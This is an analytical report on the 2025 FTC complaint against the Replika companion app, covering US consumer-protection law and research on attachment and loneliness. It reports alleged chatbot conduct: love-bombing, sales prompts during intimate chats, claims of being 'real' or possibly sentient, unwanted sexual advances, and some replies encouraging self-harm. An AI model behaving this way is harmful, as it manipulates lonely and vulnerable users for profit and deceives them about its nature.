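# The January 2025 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission against the Replika companion app

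## Replika and the law before the complaint

Replika is a companion app, a chatbot marketed as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Luka, Inc., a San Francisco company, owns and runs it. On 28 January 2025 three US advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka. The FTC is the federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The groups alleged that Luka advertised Replika deceptively, designed it to make users emotionally dependent, and profited from that dependence. Their filing is not a lawsuit and carries no finding by the FTC.

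### The app and its business

Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, co-founded Luka around 2012 at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Luka's main product at the time was a chatbot that recommended restaurants. By Kuyda's account, after a friend died in 2015, she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot, which helped her remember their conversations. Replika grew out of that experiment, and Luka released it to the public in November 2017. Chow (2025) writes in the Time article *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that Kuyda hoped it would give lonely people a supportive friend who was always there.

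At first, users trained the chatbot by answering a series of questions. As generative AI improved, the replies became more varied, and Luka also programmed the bots for romantic conversation. Chow contrasts Replika's bots with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which mostly remind users that they are not human and cannot feel. Replika's replies often read as if a person with a past had written them, with stories about family, mental health and old relationships. The app also keeps a "diary" of the character's supposed thoughts and memories.

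Replika's published user counts grew quickly. Wired reported 2 million users in January 2018, and a Harvard Business School case study put the figure at 10 million in January 2023. Kuyda told The Verge in August 2024 that the total had passed 30 million. Business Insider reported more than 40 million in October 2025, in an article on Kuyda's departure as chief executive. These figures look like total sign-ups to date, so they don't show how many people still use the app or how many pay for it.

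Luka makes its money from subscriptions. The free version of Replika is a "friend", and a subscription unlocks other relationships, such as "partner" or "spouse", along with images and calls. In early 2023 the full version cost about $70 a year, according to the blogger giovanh, a fierce critic of the company. Kuyda has said that most paying subscribers had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and one published figure is 60%. Romance was therefore a large part of what Luka sold, which is why the events of February 2023 upset its customers so much.

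### Italy's order and the end of erotic chat

At the start of that month the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, barred Replika from using personal data. It cited the risks to emotionally vulnerable people and the fact that nothing screened minors out of sexual conversations. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so an order about data amounted to a block on the service in Italy. (The Garante went on to fine Luka in 2025.)

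Within days of the Italian order, Luka had removed erotic chat from the app, both in Italy and elsewhere. The order may not have been the direct cause, because giovanh dates the first filtered conversations to January, before the Garante acted. Late that month, when users said they were worried about losing romantic features, Kuyda told them, "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!" On 12 February she announced that the filters were permanent and that Luka needed them to keep the app safe.

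Kuyda said that Luka had never meant Replika for erotic conversation, and company representatives said explicit chats made up just 5% of the total. Users rejected this and pointed to the sexually suggestive adverts that had brought many of them to the app. Some had bought a year's subscription weeks earlier, and giovanh complained that Luka gave no automatic refunds, so each customer had to dispute the charge with Apple.

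Most of the angry posts, though, were about changes in the companions rather than money. Users said their companion's personality had changed overnight and that it now responded to affection with scripted refusals. One wrote that they wanted back a "dear friend of over 3 years". For more than a week, the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum kept a list of mental health resources, including suicide hotlines, at the top of the page. A user named Richard told Insider that the loss had sent him into a depression with suicidal thoughts. He had come to regard the app as "highly addictive".

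The forum posts show that some users' attachment was very strong. They don't show how common such attachment was among millions of users, because people who post on a forum in a crisis are the most attached and the most upset. The posts are also awkward evidence for a regulator, because these users were protesting against the removal of a feature, and several wanted it back. On 25 March 2023 Reuters reported that Luka had restored erotic roleplay for users who had joined before February.

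Replika came up in a British criminal case the same year. Police had arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, and he told them he was there to kill the Queen. He had started using Replika earlier that month and had discussed his plan with the chatbot at length. Prosecutors suggested that its replies had bolstered him.

### What makes a practice deceptive

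The US has no general statute on companion apps comparable to the law the Garante enforced in Italy. The FTC can instead use Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45), which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice violates Section 5 if it is either unfair or deceptive, and the tests for the two differ considerably.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that an advert fooled anyone.

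The FTC judges advertising by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, that consumer is an ordinary member of the group. The FTC's examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who "might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated cure claims". Lonely people are not among the examples, but the same reasoning would apply to them if the FTC could show that a company had aimed its adverts at them.

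The FTC also judges an advert by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. A seller may break the law by attracting a customer with a deceptive advert, even if the customer learns the truth before paying. On this approach, a notice inside an app that its chatbot is not a therapist would not automatically excuse an advert that implied it was.

The FTC does not hold advertisers responsible for every silly misreading (its example is someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark). Nor does it usually pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, although it once rejected that defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". A promise that a chatbot "cares" is probably closer to puffery than a promise that it reduces anxiety. The FTC is also slower to act over products that are cheap,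 often bought and easy to judge, because their sellers depend on repeat custom. That reasoning probably does not extend to a free companion app, since few users can tell from trying one how it affects their mental health.

The FTC is stricter about health claims. It treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material, so it does not have to prove separately that they are. It also expects advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim, because an objective statement about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. If the seller has none, that implied statement is false and the advert is deceptive, even if the product later turns out to work. The FTC took this position in a 1972 decision about the drug company Pfizer and reaffirmed it in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation. For health benefits, it normally asks for "competent and reliable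 scientific evidence", and customer testimonials do not meet that standard.

### What makes a practice unfair

A company can break the unfairness rule without telling a single lie. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), which Congress added in 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
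- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The test comes from the Policy Statement on Unfairness, which the FTC sent to two senators in 1980 and which is still the best guide to the test's wording. Substantial injury usually means financial harm, but it can also include unwarranted risks to health and safety, or a small harm to a large number of people. The commissioners wrote that emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", but added in a footnote that the FTC might possibly consider emotional effects in an extreme case where someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury.

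This is the hardest part of Section 5 for anyone who objects to emotional dependence on an app. Subscriptions that users would not otherwise have bought easily fit the test, but grief or craving is hard to fit under it unless it leads to harm the FTC can identify, such as an injury to health.

An app maker can argue that users could avoid harm by deleting the app, and the FTC normally expects people to look at the alternatives and pick the best. But in 1980 the FTC also wrote that some sales techniques stop people from making their own decisions, and that most of its unfairness cases concern such behaviour. Its examples included a firm whose servicemen took home furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the owner agreed to buy parts or services, and a dance studio whose sales teams would not let customers leave the room without signing a contract. It added that sellers may also exert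 "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", as when they promote fraudulent cures to cancer patients. The commissioners admitted that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and said they would act on it only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. The 1980 examples do not settle whether a chatbot's well-timed appeal to a lonely user is the same kind of practice.

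The FTC must also weigh a practice's benefits and the burdens of any remedy against the harm, so the comfort some users found in Replika would count in Luka's favour. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but since 1994 it has not been able to base a finding of unfairness mainly on that policy.

### The 2024 rule on fake testimonials

Section 5 is limited as a deterrent because companies are seldom fined for a first offence. The FTC usually orders the company to stop, and penalties follow only if the company disobeys. When the agency announced its rule on reviews in 2024, it said that a Supreme Court decision, AMG Capital Management v. FTC, had hindered its efforts to recover money for consumers.

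The rule was meant to help with this. The five commissioners approved it unanimously, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). It bans businesses from creating or selling reviews and testimonials that are attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, or that misrepresent a real customer's experience. It also bans them from spreading such testimonials if they knew, or should have known, that the testimonials were false. The FTC can seek civil penalties from knowing violators straight away, up to $51,744 per violation in 2024.

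The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). That was three months before the groups filed their request about Replika. Any fake testimonial that a company had stopped using before the rule took effect would fall under the ordinary deception test, without the rule's penalties. The FTC took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

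### Asking the FTC to act

Encode stated that the groups filed under 16 CFR § 2.2. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), anyone can submit a complaint through a website, by telephone or in a signed statement that describes the alleged violation and gives whatever supporting information is available, with no special form required. Private groups have used this route for years. The FTC's list of earlier petitions includes one from Catholic Charities in 2009 about immigration consultants and one from the soap maker Dr. Bronner's about "Fair Trade Certified" labels.

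A person or group that files a complaint with the FTC has almost no control over what happens next and is not a party to any resulting case. The regulation does not require the FTC to respond and sets no deadline for doing so. The agency acts only in the public interest, not to settle private disputes.

If the staff open an investigation, the commissioners can pass a resolution that lets any one of them issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify. When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue formal charges. The statute also calls this document a complaint, but this kind comes from the government and begins a legal proceeding. The company can settle without admitting liability or contest the charges before an administrative law judge, and it can appeal a final order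 to a federal court. The FTC can also go directly to court for an injunction.

FTC investigations are "ordinarily nonpublic", according to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), though the FTC may confirm one if the company has already disclosed it or if the commissioners decide that the public interest calls for it. When the FTC says nothing about a request to investigate, an outsider cannot tell whether its staff are investigating or have put the request aside.

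## What the three groups alleged in January 2025

### The complainants and their aims

Two of the three complainants, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, are youth groups that campaign on technology policy. Sam Hiner is the Alliance's executive director, and Encode describes itself as a youth voice for bipartisan AI policy. The third, the Tech Justice Law Project, brings lawsuits. According to its *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the Replika filing builds on its case against Character.AI, which makes a rival companion app. Several families had sued Character.AI by January 2025. One plaintiff, Megan Garcia, blames her 14-year-old son's suicide partly on his romantic relationship with a chatbot, according to The Independent's *Chatbots*.

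The groups' larger aim, Chow reports, was to get Congress to regulate companion apps. One idea was to make the companies fiduciaries, which would oblige them to put their users' interests first. Another was to require safeguards around suicide and self-harm. The Young People's Alliance also wanted the Food and Drug Administration to classify chatbots that offer therapy as Class II medical devices, which would have to meet standards of safety and effectiveness. In June 2025 it and the Tech Justice Law Project joined some twenty other organisations in the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a further request for an investigation, this time into chatbots that impersonate therapists.

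Congress seemed unlikely to act soon. In 2024, even bipartisan bills against deepfake pornography failed to pass both chambers. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House, where members raised privacy and free speech concerns. The FTC already had rules on deceptive advertising and manipulative design, so the groups could ask it to act without waiting for a new law.

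Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance expected the First Amendment to obstruct any regulation, and Character.AI was already arguing in the Florida case that the amendment protects what chatbots write. A false advertising claim is safer because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. That may be one reason the groups put the adverts first, although their complaint about Replika's design is more ambitious.

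### The advertising

The groups alleged that Luka promised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project wrote that Luka aimed its adverts at vulnerable people and claimed in them that Replika could resolve loneliness and relationship difficulties. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said Luka was promising, in his words rather than the company's, a "professional girlfriend and therapist" who would treat users' mental illness.

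The 2022 study *Too human and not human enough*, by Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, quotes Replika's App Store listing. Luka invited people "going through depression, anxiety, or a rough patch" to use the app, and said that it "genuinely cares about you". Luka did not say in the quoted passage that Replika treats depression. The FTC would have to decide whether the overall impression would lead a depressed reader to believe that it does.

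The groups also objected to claims about how well Replika teaches languages and coaches people on money. These claims have little to do with loneliness, but they may be easier for a regulator to handle because a company can test whether its app improves someone's Spanish, for example, before advertising that it does. If Luka made such a claim without evidence, the FTC could call it deceptive without showing that the app teaches badly.

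The groups also alleged that Luka misstated scientific research, including studies of whether Replika helps its users. They did not name the studies in their public statements. Published research had reported benefits that Luka could quote. The FTC would need to compare each advert with the paper it cited to see whether Luka had, for example, turned a few users' accounts into a general claim about effectiveness.

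The most concrete allegation, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, is that Luka ran testimonials from users who did not exist and displayed real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine.

Finally, the groups said that several of the adverts were directed at teenagers. Luka offers Replika only to adults, and the app has an age gate, but Hiner told Chow that many teenagers get round it. The age gate is a poor defence if Luka also advertises to teenagers. The FTC's *Anonymous messaging app targeting teens* (2024) describes a recent case in which the makers of the NGL messaging app agreed to pay $5 million and to stop marketing anonymous messaging apps to children and teenagers. That case also relied on a children's privacy rule and a law on online subscriptions, so it doesn't show what Section 5 could do alone.

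### The design

The groups' second set of allegations concerned the experience of using the app. They said that Luka deceived users into unhealthy attachments to a commercial product by making its chatbots as human-like as possible, including by giving them backstories and diaries.

According to Chow, Luka boasted in its adverts that users forget they are talking to an AI. Some users evidently did forget, or at least became unsure. Laestadius and colleagues found users asking, apparently in earnest, whether Replika was sentient. Replika had described itself to users as "real" and "alive", and when one asked if it was sentient, it answered "I might be". It also often told users it had missed them while they were away.

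Hiner accused Luka of "love-bombing", or overwhelming someone with affection early on to gain a hold over them. Hiner said the chatbots send intimate messages soon after sign-up to get users "hooked". Two other allegations were that the chatbots send a blurred "romantic" image that brings up an offer for the paid version when tapped, and that they suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged points in a conversation. Encode said that Luka designed the paid features, such as deeper romantic relationships and intimate images on demand, to profit from users' dependence.

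Luka may be more responsible for some of these practices than for others. It must have built the payment pop-up on purpose, but the affectionate messages could be at least partly unplanned. *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (Xie and Pentina, 2022) describes a version of Replika that favoured replies earlier users had voted up. If lonely people vote for affection, such a system will produce more of it even if nobody at the company intended that. None of the three legal conditions for an unfair practice concerns intent. Intent does matter to Hiner's claim that Luka designed the bots "to manipulate people into spending more time online", which would need evidence from inside the company.

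### The alleged harms and the remedy

The groups said that Replika put its users at risk of mental, financial and social harm. Chow lists online addiction, anxiety offline and the displacement of human relationships. Hiner feared that the app would worsen the loneliness Luka offers to relieve. Billen also accused Luka of exploiting users' personal data. The groups considered young people and neurodivergent users especially vulnerable.

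The three groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka and take "appropriate enforcement action". Encode said it also wanted other companion services to operate honestly and with safeguards. An order against Luka would not bind those companies, though it could show them what the FTC considers illegal.

### The evidence on attachment and harm

In his report on the filing, Chow cited several earlier studies alongside the allegations. In a 2023 study directly relevant to love-bombing, researchers found that Replika's chatbots tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and that users became attached in as little as two weeks. If the finding is right, it supports Hiner's description of the bots' behaviour. But two weeks is the shortest time, and Chow does not give the typical time or the number of participants. To show that the presents caused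 the attachment, the researchers would also need a comparison with users whose chatbots did not give presents.

Xie and Pentina's study is the source for Chow's statement that users were becoming deeply connected or addicted to their bots. They interviewed 14 users. They recruited 12 of them by messaging 42 people who had recently posted more than once on a Replika forum on Reddit. Nine users reported some attachment. Four of those described themselves as "deeply connected and attached" or even addicted, and the other five spoke of a "connection". The researchers themselves saw signs of addiction in one person, who said time spent with the chatbot had harmed his real life.

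These interviews show that people can become strongly attached to Replika, and they suggest how. Most participants had downloaded the app because they were lonely, many during the pandemic, and some had just been through a break-up or an illness. They turned to the chatbot when they were anxious or bored, and those who felt close to it expected to be sad if they lost it. But four out of 14 isn't a reliable basis for estimating a rate among millions of users, especially since the researchers recruited mainly from people who liked Replika enough to post about it. Xie and Pentina called the study a pilot and said the sample did not fully represent Replika's users. They also warned about teenagers, though their youngest interviewee was 18.

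Some interview participants also said that talking to Replika had made them more open with their friends, and the researchers concluded that such chatbots could serve therapeutic purposes. In a follow-up, *Friend, mentor, lover* (2023), Xie, Pentina and Hancock used qualitative and quantitative methods to study how engagement with a chatbot leads to dependence. They found that attachment strengthens the effect of engagement on the relationship.

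In the larger study, Laestadius and colleagues searched Replika's Reddit forum for posts containing words such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicide". After discarding irrelevant results, they had 582 posts from 500 accounts, written between 2017 and 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts contained both. The ratio is weak evidence about users in general because the researchers had searched for words associated with distress. The forum had 36,800 members in late 2021, a small fraction of Replika's millions of users.

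The posts describe emotional dependence in fair detail. Laestadius and colleagues use the term for excessive attachment that persists even when the relationship causes distress. They found that it differed from a compulsive phone habit because users thought the chatbot needed them. One user felt guilty for neglecting a Replika and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another wrote that the chatbot "began to cry" when told it was about to be deleted.

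Some users posted screenshots of more serious failures, in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence. Other users, who had been suicidal, said it had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Most of the lonely users said they had been lonely before they found the app, which makes it hard to blame Replika for their isolation. Some thought the app had improved their social skills.

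Users in the study reported that Luka moved many free features into its paid subscription in late 2020. Several people who could not afford to pay said they were struggling emotionally, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal feelings. This episode is particularly relevant to the allegation that Luka profits from attachment, and the reported distress is closer to the sort of harm the FTC recognises than a general complaint about craving is. However, the accounts are anonymous, nobody has checked them against medical records or Luka's data, and they concern an older version of the chatbot.

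Chow also cites a study that found companion chatbots increased users' social anxiety offline, and a Vice report that Replika's bots had sexually harassed people. Anxious people have more reason to prefer a chatbot, which could also explain a link between anxiety and chatbot use. The strength of the study's finding therefore depends on how well the researchers ruled this out. The Vice report is evidence that some users received unwanted sexual messages, but it doesn't establish how many did.

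The research gave the FTC reasonable grounds to ask questions, but it did not show that Replika leaves its users worse off overall. Neither Xie and Pentina nor Laestadius and colleagues compared users with similar people who did not use the app. The Independent noted in early 2025 that legislators had little data on companion apps.

### A fake testimonial as deception

The groups made their own legal argument in the complaint. Separately applying the FTC's tests to two of their examples suggests that the advertising case would be much easier to prove than the design case.

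Suppose Luka ran an advert in which a named woman says Replika cured her anxiety, with a real person's Instagram handle under her photograph. The FTC would first have to establish what the advert conveys. A reasonable viewer would think a real customer had used the app and felt better, and the handle makes this more believable. If no such customer exists, the advert is likely to mislead. To check, FTC staff could ask Luka for its records and contact the owner of the handle.

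The claim must also be material, and the FTC presumes that health claims are. People deciding whether to try an app for anxiety would care whether it had helped someone else. Proof that Replika reduces anxiety in other people would not help Luka, because the customer in the advert would still be invented.

Luka could say that the advert was an obvious dramatisation with an actor, but a real person's handle would make this hard to argue. It might have more success disputing responsibility for material that an outside marketing firm produced. That would matter most if the FTC sought civil penalties under its 2024 rule on testimonials, because those penalties depend on what the company knew. The FTC would also have to show that the advert ran after the rule took effect in October 2024. Luka would find it hard to claim that it had no warning, because the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), published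 that September, told businesses that posting fake reviews might violate both the FTC Act and the rule.

### A blurred image as unfairness

Suppose a lonely man has been talking to his Replika every night for a month. During an intimate conversation, it sends him a blurred picture. When he taps on it, a pop-up offers him a subscription, and he pays. FTC staff could easily confirm that this happens by opening an account and recording the screen. A reviewer quoted in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) complained of a similar attempt to sell a $110 subscription. It would be harder to show that the practice meets all three conditions for unfairness.

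The first is substantial injury. A subscription is inexpensive, but small losses can qualify if enough people suffer them. However, a man who wanted the picture, saw the price and received what he paid for has not obviously lost anything. The FTC would need evidence that many users bought subscriptions they would not otherwise have chosen, and later regretted it. Refund requests might help, and so might any internal tests in which Luka compared sales from prompts at emotionally charged moments with sales from prompts at neutral ones. Outside groups have no access to such records, which is a good reason for them to ask for an investigation.

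Another question is whether he could reasonably have avoided the injury, since he could have closed the pop-up. The pressure was more tangible in the FTC's older cases, where a homeowner with a dismantled furnace could not simply refuse the sale. The groups' best answer is that emotional dependence weakens a person's ability to refuse, and that Luka created the dependence before it made the offer. This argument would be more persuasive for a 15-year-old, or for someone Luka had reason to know was in crisis, than for an adult who enjoys the game.

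The last condition concerns benefits. Subscriptions pay for the free version, which some people find comforting, and even some of the users Laestadius and colleagues studied defended Luka's need for revenue. Luka could add that paid upgrades are ordinary in free apps. Games lock later levels, and newspapers show the start of an article before asking for money. If a blurred image were unfair merely because it makes people want to see the rest, much of the app economy would be illegal.

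That objection defeats any general argument against selling upgrades, but it is weaker against the particular practice the groups describe. They allege that the app prompts users to upgrade while playing the role of a girlfriend, and because they have just confided something, which a newspaper's paywall doesn't do. The FTC could also ask for a narrow remedy, such as a ban on sales prompts during intimate conversations, which would leave Luka free to sell subscriptions elsewhere in the app. A narrow remedy would have fewer drawbacks to weigh in the comparison, but proof of injury would still be missing.

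The FTC might do better to treat some of these images as deceptive. If the chatbot's message leads users to expect that a tap will reveal the picture, and they aren't told about payment until after they tap, the FTC could argue that Luka misled them about the price. It would have to show that the message was likely to mislead reasonable users and affect their choices, but it wouldn't have to address the harder question of whether they were emotionally dependent.

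## Luka's response and the later research

Chow reported on the day of the filing that Luka had not responded to Time's repeated requests for comment on the complaint. No later public reply has turned up from the company, Kuyda or Dmytro Klochko, who became chief executive in 2025. Luka does answer some criticism, and its spokesperson Minju Song responded in October 2025 when WIRED, for *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, asked about a study of manipulative replies by companion apps. But a company that may face an investigation has good legal reasons to keep quiet, so Luka's silence about the complaint is weak evidence either way.

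Accounts differ on when Kuyda stepped down. Rödder writes in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that she left in early 2025 to found a software company called Wabi and remains an adviser to Luka. Business Insider did not cover her departure until that October. Both could be right if the news came out late, but it is unclear whether Kuyda or Klochko was in charge when the groups filed.

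### Kuyda's defence

Kuyda gave her fullest defence of Replika to Rödder in October 2025, in an interview that MindSite News published in February 2026. Neither mentions the complaint in the published version.

Kuyda said that Replika tells people it is an AI. She thinks a relationship with it can be worthwhile even though it isn't human, since people have deep relationships with dogs and cats. She pointed out that loneliness was widespread before companion apps existed, and she thinks the apps can help people out of it. She also cited research that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. She accepted that there was "a big risk" and that studies finding harm might be partly right, and said that responsibility lay with the founders of these apps.

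Rödder asked why users only have to state their age. Kuyda answered that most users are over 30 and many over 40, and that checking identity documents would force Luka to store them alongside extremely sensitive data. This objection is serious because a leak linking people's names to their intimate conversations could do great damage. Luka relies on lighter checks. In a blog post from before the complaint, Replika described an age gate and a system that asks for the birthday again or suspends access when a user mentions being underage.

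Kuyda wants the industry to develop standards with researchers, and she thinks regulation can do little except ban things. In 2024 she told the Washington Post that a company can't account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved greatly.

These remarks don't answer the specific charges. Even if Kuyda is right on every point, Luka could still have invented a testimonial, misquoted a study or sent blurred pictures to sell subscriptions. The age of most users doesn't refute the allegation that some adverts were directed at teenagers.

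Some of her comments could be awkward for Luka. She told Rödder that people can think of Replika as a "therapist, friend and partner all in one", but Replika has a help page explaining why the app cannot replace human relationships or therapy, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A former chief executive's interview remark is not an advert, but the FTC could ask whether Luka's adverts gave the same impression.

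Kuyda also said that only a small number of people use Replika for romantic relationships. A 2022 Harvard case study put the share at around half, and she had said that most paying subscribers were in one. Usage may have changed since then, but she gave no figure. When Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy might tie users more closely to the app, she replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" This reply comes closest to answering the allegation that Luka profits from dependence, but its strength depends on whether Replika does help users.

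### The study of student users

Kuyda described her main evidence as "a study we did with Harvard that was published in Nature". She probably meant *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey covering Replika, loneliness and suicide. Its four authors were at Stanford, and it appeared in npj Mental Health Research, a specialist journal from Nature's publisher, not in Nature. Naming Harvard and Nature makes the survey sound weightier than it is, but a slip in conversation doesn't show that Luka misrepresented research in its adverts, as the groups allege.

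Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021. All had used Replika for more than a month, and about three quarters lived in the US. The researchers emailed people from a list of app users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely.

About 63% described at least one benefit, such as having someone to talk to without being judged. About 18% described something like therapy. Thirty people, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, which the abstract describes more loosely as halting "suicidal ideation". Few reported harm. One participant felt dependent on the app, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five said paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable.

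The thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey can't show that Replika prevented suicides. The researchers compared the thirty only with the other 976 Replika users, not with similar students who didn't use the app. By requiring a month's use, they also left out people who quit sooner. They warned of selection bias and called for more study before anyone drew conclusions.

Kuyda's phrase "a study we did" suggests that Luka took part. The methods section doesn't include the source of the user list, though Luka is the obvious one. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence funded the study, according to the *Author Correction* (2024) that the journal published three weeks later.

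Other users have given similar accounts. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion chatbot users described only positive effects, compared with 25% of non-users asked about such relationships. One user thought that caring for a Replika had probably prevented two suicides. However, people who keep using an app are likely to think well of it, and a user's belief about what would have happened without it is hard to check. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, discusses the 3% figure alongside a test by Pichowicz and colleagues, who found that none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

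### Experiments on loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), who ran the separate Harvard experiments, criticised the student survey in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* because lonely people may be more likely to choose Replika. They had taken their own research question from an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, who all said the app reduced loneliness.

In one experiment, the researchers measured people's loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as the human did, and more than the videos did. In a week-long experiment with daily conversations, the companion kept reducing loneliness. A further test suggested that it worked mainly because people felt heard.

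These experiments can show cause and effect, at least for how people feel over a week. They support Kuyda's general claim that a chatbot can make someone less lonely, but they didn't test Replika. The week-long experiment used a chatbot based on GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

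The best direct test of Replika is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). The study randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

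The strongest trial of Replika found neither the relief from loneliness that Luka might want to advertise nor the damage to people's social lives that the groups might want to show. But only 78 people finished in the Replika group, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They also recruited from a general research panel and asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive. Someone who turns to Replika after a break-up and talks to it for hours every night may respond quite differently.

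The one difference between the groups was in their wish for company or support. After one week and again after two, Replika users rated theirs at about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. The gap had disappeared by day 21. Talking to a chatbot may have encouraged people to seek company, or it may have left them wanting more company than it gave them.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who most wanted social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like. Those who saw it that way reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. The pattern fits the groups' view that human-like design matters most for people who crave connection, but it doesn't show that the design harms them. It is only a correlation, and the separate measure of social health showed no matching change.

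Kuyda's point that Replika tells users it is an AI looks weaker given how users respond to the app. In the student survey she appears to have cited, 90% of participants thought of Replika as human-like and 62% as software, so many thought of it as both. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas (2026), for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. If Luria is right, telling users that Replika is an AI prevents one kind of deception but does little to prevent emotional dependence.

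### Studies of longer use from 2026

Three weeks is a short time for dependence to develop. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second, and to use them more for companionship and tell them more about themselves. Heavier users in the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

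One would expect this both if chatbots were displacing human relationships, as the groups fear, and if people whose social lives were shrinking turned to chatbots for company. The researchers measured in-person contact, chatbot use and well-being together at the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first or show cause. The links were also weak, and chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were missing by then. The study didn't test Replika.

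Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, provide stronger evidence about cause, though they studied a different kind of product. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

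Most of these participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks. Kraut and Yang suggest that people who ask a machine for help may lose occasions for contact with other people. A companion app might displace more contact because people use it for conversation, or less if its users had nobody to talk to anyway. The same experiment with committed Replika users would be far more informative about the complaint, although some might find two weeks without their companion very hard.

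### Sexual messages and sales offers

While the loneliness research concerns the harm that the groups allege, other studies examine what the chatbots do. *AI-induced sexual harassment*, by Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, analyses Google Play reviews of Replika. The researchers collected 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. They used an OpenAI model to pick out complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot, then checked its selections by hand and kept 800.

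That is about half a percent of all the reviews collected. It may be an undercount, because the researchers dropped very short and very long reviews and didn't recheck those the model had rejected. It also doesn't measure the rate of harassment among users, most of whom never write a review.

In 93 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot made romantic or sexual advances and then offered them a subscription. Some described the same blurred pictures that the groups described. The chatbot offered one reviewer blurred lingerie photos at the seventh message, supposedly because it had missed the reviewer. Another had set Replika to be a friend and received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. These reviews are the best published support for the allegation about blurred images, since customers wrote them long before the groups filed. But they stop fifteen months before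 the filing, so they can't show what Luka was doing in January 2025.

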